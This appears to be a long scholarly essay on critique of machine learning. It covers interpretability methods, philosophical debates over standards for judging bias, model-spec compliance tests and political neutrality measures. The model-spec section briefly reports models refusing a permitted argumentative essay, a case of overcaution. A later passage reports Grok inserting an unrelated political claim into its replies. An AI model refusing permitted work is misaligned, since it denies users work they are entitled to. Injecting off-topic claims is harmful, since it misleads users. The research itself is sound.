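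In the last row, even the model's existence depends on the assumption. A researcher who understood every parameter would find nothing about better pay or schedules, because the retailer had passed over those remedies before it trained the model.

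## Does interpretability rest on assumptions of its own?

Before calculating anything, a researcher who looks for applicants' addresses inside the retailer's screener has to decide that addresses are worth looking for, where to draw the line between "nearby" and "distant", which layer to examine, and which unit to analyze, such as a direction or a single neuron. The researcher then has to name the result. If applicants from the outlying districts are also poorer, the same activations could support a "distance direction" or a "poverty direction", and the two names would lead to very different complaints about the retailer.

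Interpretability therefore involves interpretation, as critique does. How much this matters depends on whether experiments can show that a researcher chose badly.

### Whose moral categories?

Yu and colleagues found directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in language models. They took this list from moral foundations theory, and psychologists dispute it. Kurt Gray and others argue that moral judgements are all based on perceived harm. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues derive seven kinds of moral rule from different forms of cooperation. In 2023 some of the theory's own proponents, including Jonathan Haidt, split fairness into equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute).

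Subtracting one average from another gives a direction whichever scenarios a researcher chooses. Suppose a model represents equality along (1, 0) and proportionality along (0, 1). If 150 of the 200 fairness scenarios are about equal shares and 50 are about deserved rewards, the "fairness direction" will point along (0.75, 0.25), and with the opposite mix it will point along (0.25, 0.75). A critic who reported that post-training had weakened the model's representation of fairness might be describing a change in either idea or in the mixture of the two.

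Yu and colleagues checked their categories against labelled Reddit posts, a test that meaningless categories would have failed. But the labels came from the same theory as the categories, so a rival list of categories with its own labelled posts might also have passed. The researchers also chose their sparse-autoencoder features by how close they were to the five directions, so the theory shaped that result too.

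### Theories and values in an explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give two reasons why the best explanation of a network depends on who wants it. Explanations are theory-laden because they rely on the researcher's existing concepts and expectations. They are value-laden because a good explanation for one purpose may be a poor one for another.

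Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Andrews's criticism of the theory-free ideal to the researchers who study networks. They argue that sparse autoencoders depend on theory even though nobody labels their examples. Anyone who uses one assumes that the model represents concepts as directions and uses only a few of them at a time. Some versions also discard weak features, on the assumption that a feature is rarely both weak and important. If a weak feature representing an applicant's religion had a large effect on the retailer's scores, such an autoencoder could discard the evidence of that effect.

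Researchers make value judgments when they decide how precise an explanation has to be and how to measure its precision. If a tenth of the retailer's applicants live in an outlying district, an explanation that correctly predicts 95 per cent of the screener's decisions could still be wrong about half of the applicants there. An engineer who wants to simplify the software could accept this explanation, but someone investigating discrimination could not.

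Only some of these assumptions are normative. The assumption that a model uses few concepts at a time is factual, and researchers may be wrong about it. Judging an explanation by its average accuracy is normative because it treats an error about the district as no worse than an error about anyone else. Birhane and colleagues found the same preference for averages in the papers they annotated.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that every network has one correct set of parts. Depending on how researchers set up a sparse autoencoder, it may find one broad feature or split it into several narrow ones. Many researchers treat this as a fault in the tool. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. They would judge each way of dividing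 a network by how well it helps people explain, predict and change the network's behaviour for a given purpose.

They also object to loose use of the word "feature". It can mean something inside the model, such as a direction, or something in the world that the direction represents, such as a long commute. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. An experiment may show that a vehicle changes the retailer's ranking without showing whether its content is distance, poverty or ethnicity, which is what a critic most needs to know.

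Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less pluralist. They believe that a trained network contains an explanation of its behaviour in the steps it computes, and that a researcher's account is faithful to the extent that it matches those steps. Two accounts at different levels of detail could both be faithful, but an account that predicts every output would still be wrong if the model reached those outputs by different steps.

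### Directions with the same effect

Matching a model's steps is difficult because different directions can produce the same output. In the earlier two-number example, one version of the screener computed an interview score of 3*x*, so adding (2, 0) to an activation raised the score by 6. Adding (2, 5) would also raise it by 6, because *y* has no effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into the resulting change in the model's outputs. Steering by α*v* changes the outputs by about α*Jv*. If some other direction *v*₀ has no effect, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then

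*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*.

The vector *v* therefore has the same effect as *v* plus any multiple of *v*₀. Measuring only the outputs could not identify one of these vectors as the real "politeness direction".

The proof applies only to changes small enough for the approximation to hold. It also assumes that some direction has no effect, which isn't guaranteed. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers, while the model scores about 128,000 possible next tokens, so every direction could affect at least one score. *J* also varies with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect for one prompt may have one for another. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on earlier research suggesting that many directions have almost no effect in practice.

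They tested that Llama model and a smaller Qwen model, with directions for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding a random direction at right angles to the original barely changed how strongly the generated text showed each trait. The difference averaged 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which the researchers counted a difference as negligible.

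Venkatesh and Kurapath also derived a second direction for each trait, along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two directions were more than 120 degrees apart, yet steering with either produced similar text. They consider this their most striking evidence, but it may only mean that the steering was weak. The second method finds a line without determining which way along it corresponds to more of the trait. If its ten directions had strong effects, about half should have pushed the text the wrong way, but none of the ten comparisons showed a large difference.

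Even the modest version of this result matters to a critic. Successful steering shows that a vector affects the model, but part of the vector may have no effect, and the model may never use that exact direction when it isn't being steered.

### Information that a model does not use

A probe can also find information that has no detectable influence on a decision. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied this using the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and fewer after selling at a loss.

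Walsh and Barkett first described gains and losses to several language models and asked each for a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The descriptions affected the models' bets, but not in the way they affect people's. For example, the models bet more after larger realised losses.

The researchers then examined the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or already settled, and used 756 pairs to calculate a difference-of-means direction at the model's 18th layer. This direction also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts, including some written by a different model, so Gemma's activations evidently contained the distinction.

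The distinction had no clear effect on the bets once Walsh and Barkett accounted for other differences between the prompts, such as their subject and the size of the gain or loss. Prompts one standard deviation further towards "settled" drew bets 84 francs higher before this adjustment but only 5 francs higher after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a more direct test, the researchers steered the model by pushing its activations along the direction at several strengths on 648 prompts. A push of 50 towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 francs, and an equal push towards "open" raised it by 12. If the direction controlled the bets, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. The median change was zero at every strength.

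This is good evidence against the claim that Gemma bets according to this direction, but the model might still use the information in other ways. Walsh and Barkett also tried steering Gemma on an easier task, labelling each outcome as realised or on paper. A push of 100 raised the share it labelled as realised from 14 to 20 per cent, and its accuracy stayed close to chance. Perhaps Gemma makes little use of the distinction, or perhaps pushing at one layer is a poor way to change it. About a quarter of the comparisons in the betting experiment were unusable, mostly because Gemma hadn't answered in the required format.

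### Neurons or learned features?

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network to interpret. Its neurons, which each compute one number, are the obvious candidates, but some seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to separate those concepts.

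In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata had helped to find one of the standard examples of superposition, in which a network seemed to represent cars using neurons for dogs. On a second look, no later part of the network used that combination. Cammarata also blamed the messy final layer of an early image model on its architecture and weak tools. With an improved design and the same training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

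Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in one language model (counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately) have one main job. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Newer models and better tools may explain much of the increase, but so may a different idea of what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job that grew, while someone who saw only the final list might have counted two or three. Cammarata concedes in a note that the percentage depends on such decisions.

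Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, reach a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In one example, a neuron helps a model produce "John" in two different settings, one about who wrote a Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron appears to have two unrelated functions if judged only by the prompts, but it contributes to the same output in both.

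*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion study from Goodfire by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, reports more systematic tests. Given a description of what activates a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied to zero, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent, an effect they call modest.

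Other researchers soon questioned how far these results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested trying nonsense, malicious prompts and the documents that developers use to shape a model's character. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research blog inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a greater number of them. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Burrell's problem of scale would remain even if all 286,000 neurons had clear meanings.

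Each side may also be partly right, but about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a model's layers read and update, but not in the neurons. A unit can also be useful without being the only correct one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A researcher with labels and a narrow question might therefore choose a classifier, while one who doesn't yet know what to look for might start with neurons.

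### What a causal test can refute

Experiments have overturned several of these interpretations, so researchers can't find whatever they like in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, and they adapt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that an activation represents something. The activation must carry information about that thing. The model must use the information, so that removing it makes the model worse at the task. And it must be possible to cause errors by inserting the information where it doesn't belong.

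In Walsh and Barkett's betting task, Gemma's direction met the first condition, but there was no good evidence that it met the other two. The evidence for the second condition was stronger for Karvonen and Marks's race and gender directions, because interview decisions mostly stopped depending on race and gender when the researchers removed those directions. Few readings of a chatbot's prose are tested in a comparable way. Bajohr offered two explanations of the "woims" post but had no experiment to decide between them.

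A failed test can be ambiguous, though. If steering has no effect, the interpretation may be wrong, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or steered too weakly. Any of these could explain the weak result on Walsh and Barkett's easier task.

A successful test doesn't prove that a direction has the right name either. If pushing a model's activations along the "loyalty" direction makes it stricter about betrayal, the direction might represent loyalty, obedience or fear of punishment. A researcher could separate the first two with a story about a soldier who disobeys orders to save his comrades. If the activations moved strongly along the direction when the model read about the soldier's act, that would count against "obedience". But researchers can only run such a test if they think of the alternative name, and those who share a theory may all overlook the same one.

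Causal tests also can't show that researchers are looking for the right things. An experiment could show that a model represents equal shares and deserved rewards separately, so that a single "fairness direction" describes it badly. But researchers couldn't learn from that experiment which of the two a fair employer should care about.

### Building as a form of criticism

A few people have tried to combine criticism of technical assumptions with technical work. The best-known is Philip Agre, who named the approach in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997). As a doctoral student at MIT in the 1980s, Agre came to doubt AI's usual account of action, in which an agent builds a model of the world, makes a plan and carries it out. He kept detailed notes on his own everyday routines and concluded that people improvise much more than this account allows.

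With his fellow student David Chapman, Agre then wrote Pengi, a program that played an arcade game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi chose each move from the current situation, without making plans. It represented things by their part in that situation, such as "the bee that is chasing me", instead of keeping a map with a separate name for every bee. The program exposed some researchers' assumption that sensible action always requires a plan, and provided a counterexample to it, although a fast arcade game suits improvisation better than a task such as organising a large event.

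Agre found this work hard partly because of the field's vocabulary. "Planning" had an exact meaning inside a program and a loose one that covered almost anything people do on purpose, so his colleagues could hear most objections to planning as requests for a better planner. They also expected a critic to produce an alternative that worked by their own standards. Agre had learned the same habits. At first he read philosophy and anthropology as vague descriptions of machines, and he made progress only when he began to learn them on their own terms. He concluded that a critical technical practice requires a split identity, half in design and half in critique.

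Pengi is a real result, but AI researchers mostly remembered it for its technique, as an early "reactive" system, and forgot much of the criticism. Agre's approach later attracted more followers among people who design interactive technology.

### Reading the pictures that networks produce

Fabian Offert and the art historian Peter Bell started instead from a tool that engineers already used. In *Perceptual Bias and Technical Metapictures* (2021), they examined feature visualisation, which produces a picture of what a unit in an image network responds to. A program starts with random pixels and gradually changes them to increase

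*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's response to the picture *x*, and *R*(*x*) is a penalty for looking unlike an ordinary photograph. Without the penalty, the result tends to look like noise, even when the unit responds very strongly. With it, people may recognise fur, wheels or eyes.

The picture therefore shows both what the network responds to and what the researchers had to add to make it recognisable. Offert and Bell use the term "perceptual bias" for the gap between how people suppose a vision system sees and how it represents images. More diverse training pictures wouldn't necessarily close this gap, because some of it comes from the system's design.

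Engineers can check this reading by varying the penalty and seeing which parts of a picture survive. Cammarata complained of a similar mistake, in which weak tools made a network look incoherent and researchers attributed the incoherence to the network itself. Offert and Bell's essay mainly analyzes how to read such pictures. It does not follow a particular normative assumption through a working system, although they also built imgs.ai, a search engine that uses neural networks to help art historians explore image collections.

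### Hermeneutics as a way to evaluate models

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, propose changes to how developers test generative AI. They draw on three ideas from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation: meaning depends on context, several interpretations can be valid at once, and conflicts between interpretations may be impossible to settle. A benchmark with one correct answer to every question suits arithmetic better than tasks like writing a condolence letter, which can be done well in many ways.

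They recommend that benchmarks be iterative, include people and measure cultural context. Evaluators could apply this to the résumé tool described earlier, which rewarded applicants for calling themselves highly motivated. They would test the tool over several exchanges instead of one, and involve applicants and recruiters, including people from cultures that discourage boasting. They would then ask whether the tool's advice was appropriate in each setting, not only whether its scores matched a standard list.

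Kommers and colleagues haven't built their own benchmark, but they point to existing ones that follow some of the principles, including a test of how human-like chatbots seem over several turns, a cultural benchmark with more than 10,000 human annotations, and a comparison of Chinese and American norms for AI-generated videos. It will be hard to tell whether a hermeneutic evaluation finds assumptions that an ordinary audit misses until somebody runs both on the same system.

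Kommers and colleagues' account of how models work is less convincing. They compare a language model's attention mechanism to the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader uses each part of a text to understand the whole and the whole to reconsider each part. In most chatbots, however, the numbers computed for a word can depend only on that word and those before it. A person who finishes a poem can reread the first line and understand it differently. The model can use the whole poem when it writes its next word, but it doesn't revise what it has already computed for the first line.

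The proposal also leaves open how to change a system in practice. If recruiters in one country like the self-praise that applicants in another find embarrassing, a benchmark can record both reactions, but someone still has to decide which one the tool should follow.

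## By what standard is an exposed assumption judged?

Suppose an image generator draws a man in 95 of every 100 pictures when users ask for "a lawyer", in a country where 60 per cent of lawyers are men. Repeated prompting could establish the first figure and a census the second, but neither would settle how often the generator should draw a man. Someone who wants the pictures to match the profession would ask for 60 men in every 100. Someone who hopes to encourage girls to study law might ask for 50, while a designer who only needs a recognisable lawyer may accept 95.

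Zuckerman (2025) notes in *Gramsci's Nightmare* that a language model writing a sentence about a woman is three to six times as likely to give her a stereotypically female job, such as nurse, as a stereotypically male one, such as engineer. A critic needs a standard as well as this measurement to call that default wrong.

### Critics who name no standard

Many critics show only that an assumption could have been otherwise, which avoids the question of what standard to judge it by. Philosophers have argued about this approach since the early 1980s, mostly over Foucault's histories of prisons and sexuality. Nancy Fraser admired the histories but asked why anyone should act on them. Foucault found power in every social relationship and declined to sort it into legitimate and illegitimate, yet he called some of it "domination" and urged people to resist it. As Lorenzini (2020) recounts in *On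 possibilising genealogy*, Fraser objected that he had no grounds for preferring struggle to submission. If he was implicitly relying on ideas of rights and dignity, he was using the liberal norms that he treated elsewhere as instruments of power.

Her objection applies to the lawyers too. A critic may show that the generator learned from old stock photographs to draw lawyers as men, and that different photographs would have led to different images. But a generator that drew equal numbers of men and women would also reflect somebody's choice, so the male default can't be wrong just because it could have been different.

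Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, finds a similar gap in Kate Crawford's 2021 book *Atlas of AI*. Crawford had examined ImageNet's categories for people, and after ImageNet's makers removed many offensive ones, she replied that the rest still carried assumptions. Separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", for instance, implied that the two look different. Brown asks whether Crawford thinks better categories could ever solve the problem, and finds five arguments in Crawford's chapter that give conflicting answers. Three imply that people could fix the classification by revising the labels, by reforming the society they come from, or by no longer sorting people as if they were objects. The other two imply that nobody could, because classifying always exercises power or because turning anything into data strips away its context.

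Brown concludes that Crawford mostly favours the argument from power, and considers her indecision productive because it shows the range of possible positions. That indecision is less helpful to someone who has to decide which categories to delete. If every category exercises power, then power alone can't explain why "loser" is a worse label than "scuba diver". Crawford accepts that it made sense to target the hateful labels, so she must also be relying on another standard.

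The best defence of critics who decline to give a standard is Freyenhagen's *A minimum of domination* (2026). Freyenhagen points out that Foucault did state an aim in a January 1984 interview, when he said that people should play their games of power "with a minimum of domination". By then Foucault used "power" for any attempt to direct what other people do, which normally leaves them some room to resist or reverse the relationship. In a state of domination, the relationship is so fixed that they have little or no such room. Freyenhagen adds that people can suffer an *effect* of domination without being in such a state, when they accept an arrangement as if it were inevitable.

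This standard is purely negative, but that can be enough for criticism. Villagers can know that their well is poisoned without knowing what the best water would be. The negative standard also explains why Foucault wouldn't prescribe solutions, since an intellectual who told people what to want would be claiming the kind of authority he distrusted.

A critic of the image generator could use this defence. If users take its male lawyers for a plain fact about the world, showing them where the default came from weakens its influence, and the critic needn't say how many women would be right. The developers do have to decide, because the generator produces a picture whenever someone asks for a lawyer, and they can't work out from the aim of minimising domination whether to draw 40 women or 50.

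Drawing on Foucault, Lorenzini argues that a history of a social arrangement also recovers the people who fought it. On his account, readers who join those people in a political "we" commit themselves to continuing their struggle. But people also fought to keep women out of the legal profession, and a critic needs a reason not to continue that struggle.

### Three standards for one lawyer

Anyone who states a standard has to defend it. Rachel Fraser (2023), in *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, sets three requirements for such a defence. The standard must be binding, unlike the rule of etiquette that an invitation written in the third person needs a reply in the third person. The critic must have grounds for thinking it is the right standard. It must also matter to the people the critic is addressing, or they will have no reason to change anything.

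An external critic judges the system by an independent theory of justice. Under a theory that public images should encourage women and men equally, the generator should draw 50 men, whatever its developer intended. The main attraction of external critique is that a company can't escape it by setting itself low goals. But the company may not accept the theory, and other theories lead to different conclusions. A libertarian, for example, might say that the pictures violate nobody's rights.

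An immanent critic judges a system by its developer's own aims. If the company promised pictures that reflect the profession, it has missed its target by 35 percentage points, and it can't easily dismiss a standard it wrote. But the critic also has to accept the company's aims where they are poor. If the promise was to mirror the profession, 60 men would be correct even if women were in the minority only because law firms had refused to hire them.

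Rachel Fraser illustrates this limit with two eighteenth-century feminists who both demanded education for women. Mary Wollstonecraft argued that it would produce better wives and mothers, which her readers already wanted. Olympe de Gouges argued that women were men's equals, which required her readers to adopt a new standard. Fraser calls criticism by existing standards "internal" and reserves "immanent" for a more ambitious method, which shows how a standard is self-defeating. In a meritocracy, for example, successful parents may pass on so many advantages that birth eventually counts for more than talent. The promise to mirror the profession isn't self-defeating in this way, because if the pictures discourage women from becoming lawyers, the profession will move towards the pictures and the promise will become easier to keep. Fraser also doubts that the ambitious method works, because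 she thinks it depends on an implausible account of what societies are, a mistaken account of where norms get their authority, or both.

A procedural answer leaves the judgement to the people affected. Its best-known source is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* describes his ideal of public debate, in which participants treat one another as equals and yield only to the better argument. Lawyers, students and users might settle on something that none of the formulas suggests, such as having the generator ask what kind of lawyer the user has in mind. But the encyclopedia also reports the objection that class, gender and race have always divided real publics. A panel drawn at random from working lawyers would be about 60 per cent men and would include nobody who had been put off the profession. The discussion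 also can't settle who counts as affected, because somebody has to decide that before it starts.

| Standard | 95 men | 60 men | 50 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| External: images should encourage women and men equally | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Immanent: the company promised to mirror the profession | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Immanent: the company promised a typical lawyer | Passes | Probably passes | Doubtful |
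| Procedural: those affected decide | Depends on who takes part | Depends on who takes part | Depends on who takes part |

### Models tested against their makers' principles

Immanent critics of language models now have long documents to work with, because some developers publish the principles they train their models to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sums up its aims by saying that Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". That sentence is too general to determine the right number of female lawyers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) made a related criticism of an earlier constitution, that it left Claude to balance the principles itself and so didn't specify what Claude should do when they conflicted.

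Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

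Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. If six answers scored 1 and six scored 5, the standard deviation would be 2. Of about 300,000 distinct scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of them.

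Zhang and colleagues then had three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judge whether five OpenAI models had followed the Model Spec. Most of the judges faulted or doubted all five answers in 1.1 per cent of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. If five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could follow them. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but also withhold dangerous information. When a request has both legitimate and harmful uses, a model may break one rule by helping and the other by refusing.

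Another scenario concerned charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another the market, and both broke the rule to take an objective point of view. The researchers conclude that what counts as objective is subjective.

The contradictions are real but fairly rare. Even in the sample with strong disagreement among OpenAI's models, about 95 per cent of scenarios had at least one answer that most judges accepted. Some shared failures may also come from the models rather than the Model Spec. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec says no topic is off limits.

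The judges also interpreted the document differently. Anthropic's model flagged 48 per cent of the answers and the other two about 36 per cent. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was only 0.42. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, OpenAI's judge found no falsehood in the resulting outline, while Anthropic's classed the omission as a breach of accuracy.

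Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *SpecEval*, checking 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements. They used each developer's own model as the judge and found gaps of up to 20 per cent. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI's researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts covering every section of the Model Spec that deals with text. Compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so its own score may have been inflated, although it used a written guide to what counted as compliance for each prompt. Guo and Wolfe warn that the prompts are simple and that the absolute scores shouldn't be taken too seriously. They also expected some improvement because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. A company can therefore improve its score by editing either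 the document or the model.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against their own maker's rules and a competitor's. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's strictest rules in 58 of 160 tests, while two Claude models broke Anthropic's in 0 of 88 and 3 of 87. This comparison favours Claude because OpenAI's Model Spec seems harder to follow; the Claude models broke its strictest rules about 19 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was also sixteen months older than the version of the Model Spec in the test. On a smaller set of tests, the newer GPT-5.5 broke the strictest rules 32 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 41 per cent.

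The choice of judge barely affected the ranking of the models, but it changed their scores considerably. When three judges graded the same sample, the rate at which GPT-4o broke OpenAI's strictest rules ranged from 22.5 to 42.5 per cent. An immanent critic can therefore say with some confidence which model follows its maker's rules more closely, but not exactly how often a model breaks them or whether the rules are good.

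### What counts as politically neutral

Governments have also started to set standards for these systems. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It warns that "ideological biases or social agendas" can distort what AI models produce, and names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive of these ideologies. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality, according to the White House's explanation quoted by LatestLY, means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily see them.

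According to Mondaq's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the order gave the government's budget office 120 days to issue guidance and agencies another 90 days to adopt procedures. The office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, and told agencies to update their procedures by 11 March 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that the order applies mainly to the government, not private companies, and allows exceptions for national security systems.

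This idea of neutrality depends on intention and disclosure. If the same rules covered the image generator, its 95 male lawyers might well pass, because nobody intended them. Secretly adding "female" to some users' prompts, much as OpenAI once did, would probably fail, but showing users the altered prompt might make it acceptable. The neutrality principle is thus more lenient towards what a model learns from its training data than towards a deliberate correction, and that leniency is itself a normative assumption. Under the truth-seeking principle, the 95 per cent result could fail, since only 60 per cent of the profession are men.

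Supporters of the order can say that the government, like any customer, may decide what it buys, and that people who rely on AI for information deserve to know when a developer has adjusted it. Gemini's implausible historical portraits gave them a good example. Opponents can answer with an immanent critique: an order that demands neutrality and then condemns one side's ideology by name doesn't meet its own standard. They also worry that companies will change their models for everybody to keep the government as a customer.

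In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published measures of political bias based on different ideas of what neutrality requires. OpenAI's test, from October, checked replies to about 500 prompts for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic's, from November, used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides and compared the quality of the two replies to each pair. It also checked for refusals and acknowledgment of opposing views. A model that inflamed both sides equally could do well on Anthropic's main comparison but would fail OpenAI's test.

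Anthropic rated its own Claude Opus 4.1 as even-handed in 95 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 89 per cent. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on whether their tone and helpfulness stay consistent across politically contrasting prompts, and it ranks the two in the opposite order, with 44.4 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 64.7 per cent for GPT-5. The percentages aren't comparable across the two tests, but a buyer who wanted the more neutral model would choose a different one depending on the test they used.

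For news reporting, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) defines neutrality as the absence of framing that implicitly favours a political position, and doesn't penalise a model for arguing one side when a user asks it to. The project relies on experts' judgement, so it faces the procedural critic's problem of who takes part. The paper acknowledges that the project would fail if people saw the experts as belonging to one political camp.

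Even-handedness also has limits. If one user asks for evidence that the climate is warming and another for evidence that it isn't, an honest model can't give both an equally strong case. None of these scores can determine which disputes deserve equal treatment, so a test designer has to decide, and people on different sides will disagree about which ones do.

The administration and its critics can even agree about what a model assumes. Zuckerman, writing from the left, accepts research suggesting that language models have a broadly liberal outlook, and says their values are closer to his own than to Elon Musk's. He still worries, because the values come from the people who wrote most of the internet, who are disproportionately Western, educated and rich. His Kashmiri colleague found that ChatGPT could begin a good story set in London or Paris, but filled one set in Srinagar with generic details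 of a developing country. Musk's company has tried to change its chatbot, Grok, by rewriting its hidden instructions, and in May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

The order's remedy is to keep progressive judgements out of the models the government buys. Zuckerman would rather see alternative models built around very different cultural values. Many of the societies he has in mind are more conservative than he is about religion and the family, so his remedy could produce models that American progressives like less than today's.

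## Does exposing an assumption change anything?

A critic can find an assumption, defend a standard by which it is wrong, and publish both without changing anything. The people responsible may already know about the assumption, may not care, or may correct only the figure that embarrassed them. Literary scholars and sociologists were debating whether exposure works long before chatbots existed, and the same debate now applies to critiques of machine learning.

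### Who still needs to be told?

In a 1997 essay, the literary scholar Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick described "paranoid reading", the habit of expecting to find hidden power everywhere and trusting that revealing it will do some good. That trust makes sense only if the audience doesn't already know and would object if it did. Sedgwick recalled asking the activist and scholar Cindy Patton about rumours that someone had engineered or spread HIV deliberately. Patton answered that she would learn little even from proof, because she already knew that the United States placed little value on the lives of Black people, gay men and drug users.

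The French sociologist Bruno Latour made a different complaint in *Why Has Critique Run Out of Steam?* (2004). He accused critics of a "double gesture", which Malazita (2023) explains in *Critique Is the Steam*. First the critic says that an object has no value except what people project onto it. Then the critic says that larger forces, such as capitalism, made them project it. On this view, a manager who trusts the retailer's ranking is wrong about both the ranking and her own reasons for trusting it, and only the critic can see either mistake. As Bajohr notes, Latour also feared that this style of unmasking could turn into conspiracy thinking and serve reactionary ends. Political opponents can use the same style. The US executive order against "woke AI", for example, also treats outputs that look neutral as possible carriers of a social agenda.

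In *The Limits of Critique*, the literary scholar Rita Felski argues that suspicious reading achieves little politically and that scholars practise it partly because advisers and committees reward them for it. She would rather study why people become attached to particular works. *The question of AI authorship* (2026) applies her ideas to machine-written text and suggests that readers could be open to the ways it might "celebrate multiplicity". Such openness may suit a reader of poems, but it offers little to someone whose welfare application a model has flagged as suspicious.

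Malazita notices that Felski applies the double gesture to critics themselves when she attributes their faith in critique to the institutions that reward it. So she evidently thinks this kind of explanation is sometimes right. Malazita reads Latour as wanting better critique rather than less of it, and wants humanities scholars to use critique to change institutions, including computer science departments.

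In a 2023 review that Bajohr quotes, Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal asked who "needs to know that this or that technology is not neutral", and wondered whether it might be the critics of technology more than anyone. This is a strong objection to repeating the general claim that technology is not neutral, which few readers of such criticism would deny. The objection is much weaker against a particular finding, because someone at a hospital could accept that no technology is neutral and still not know that the hospital's software was passing over sick Black patients.

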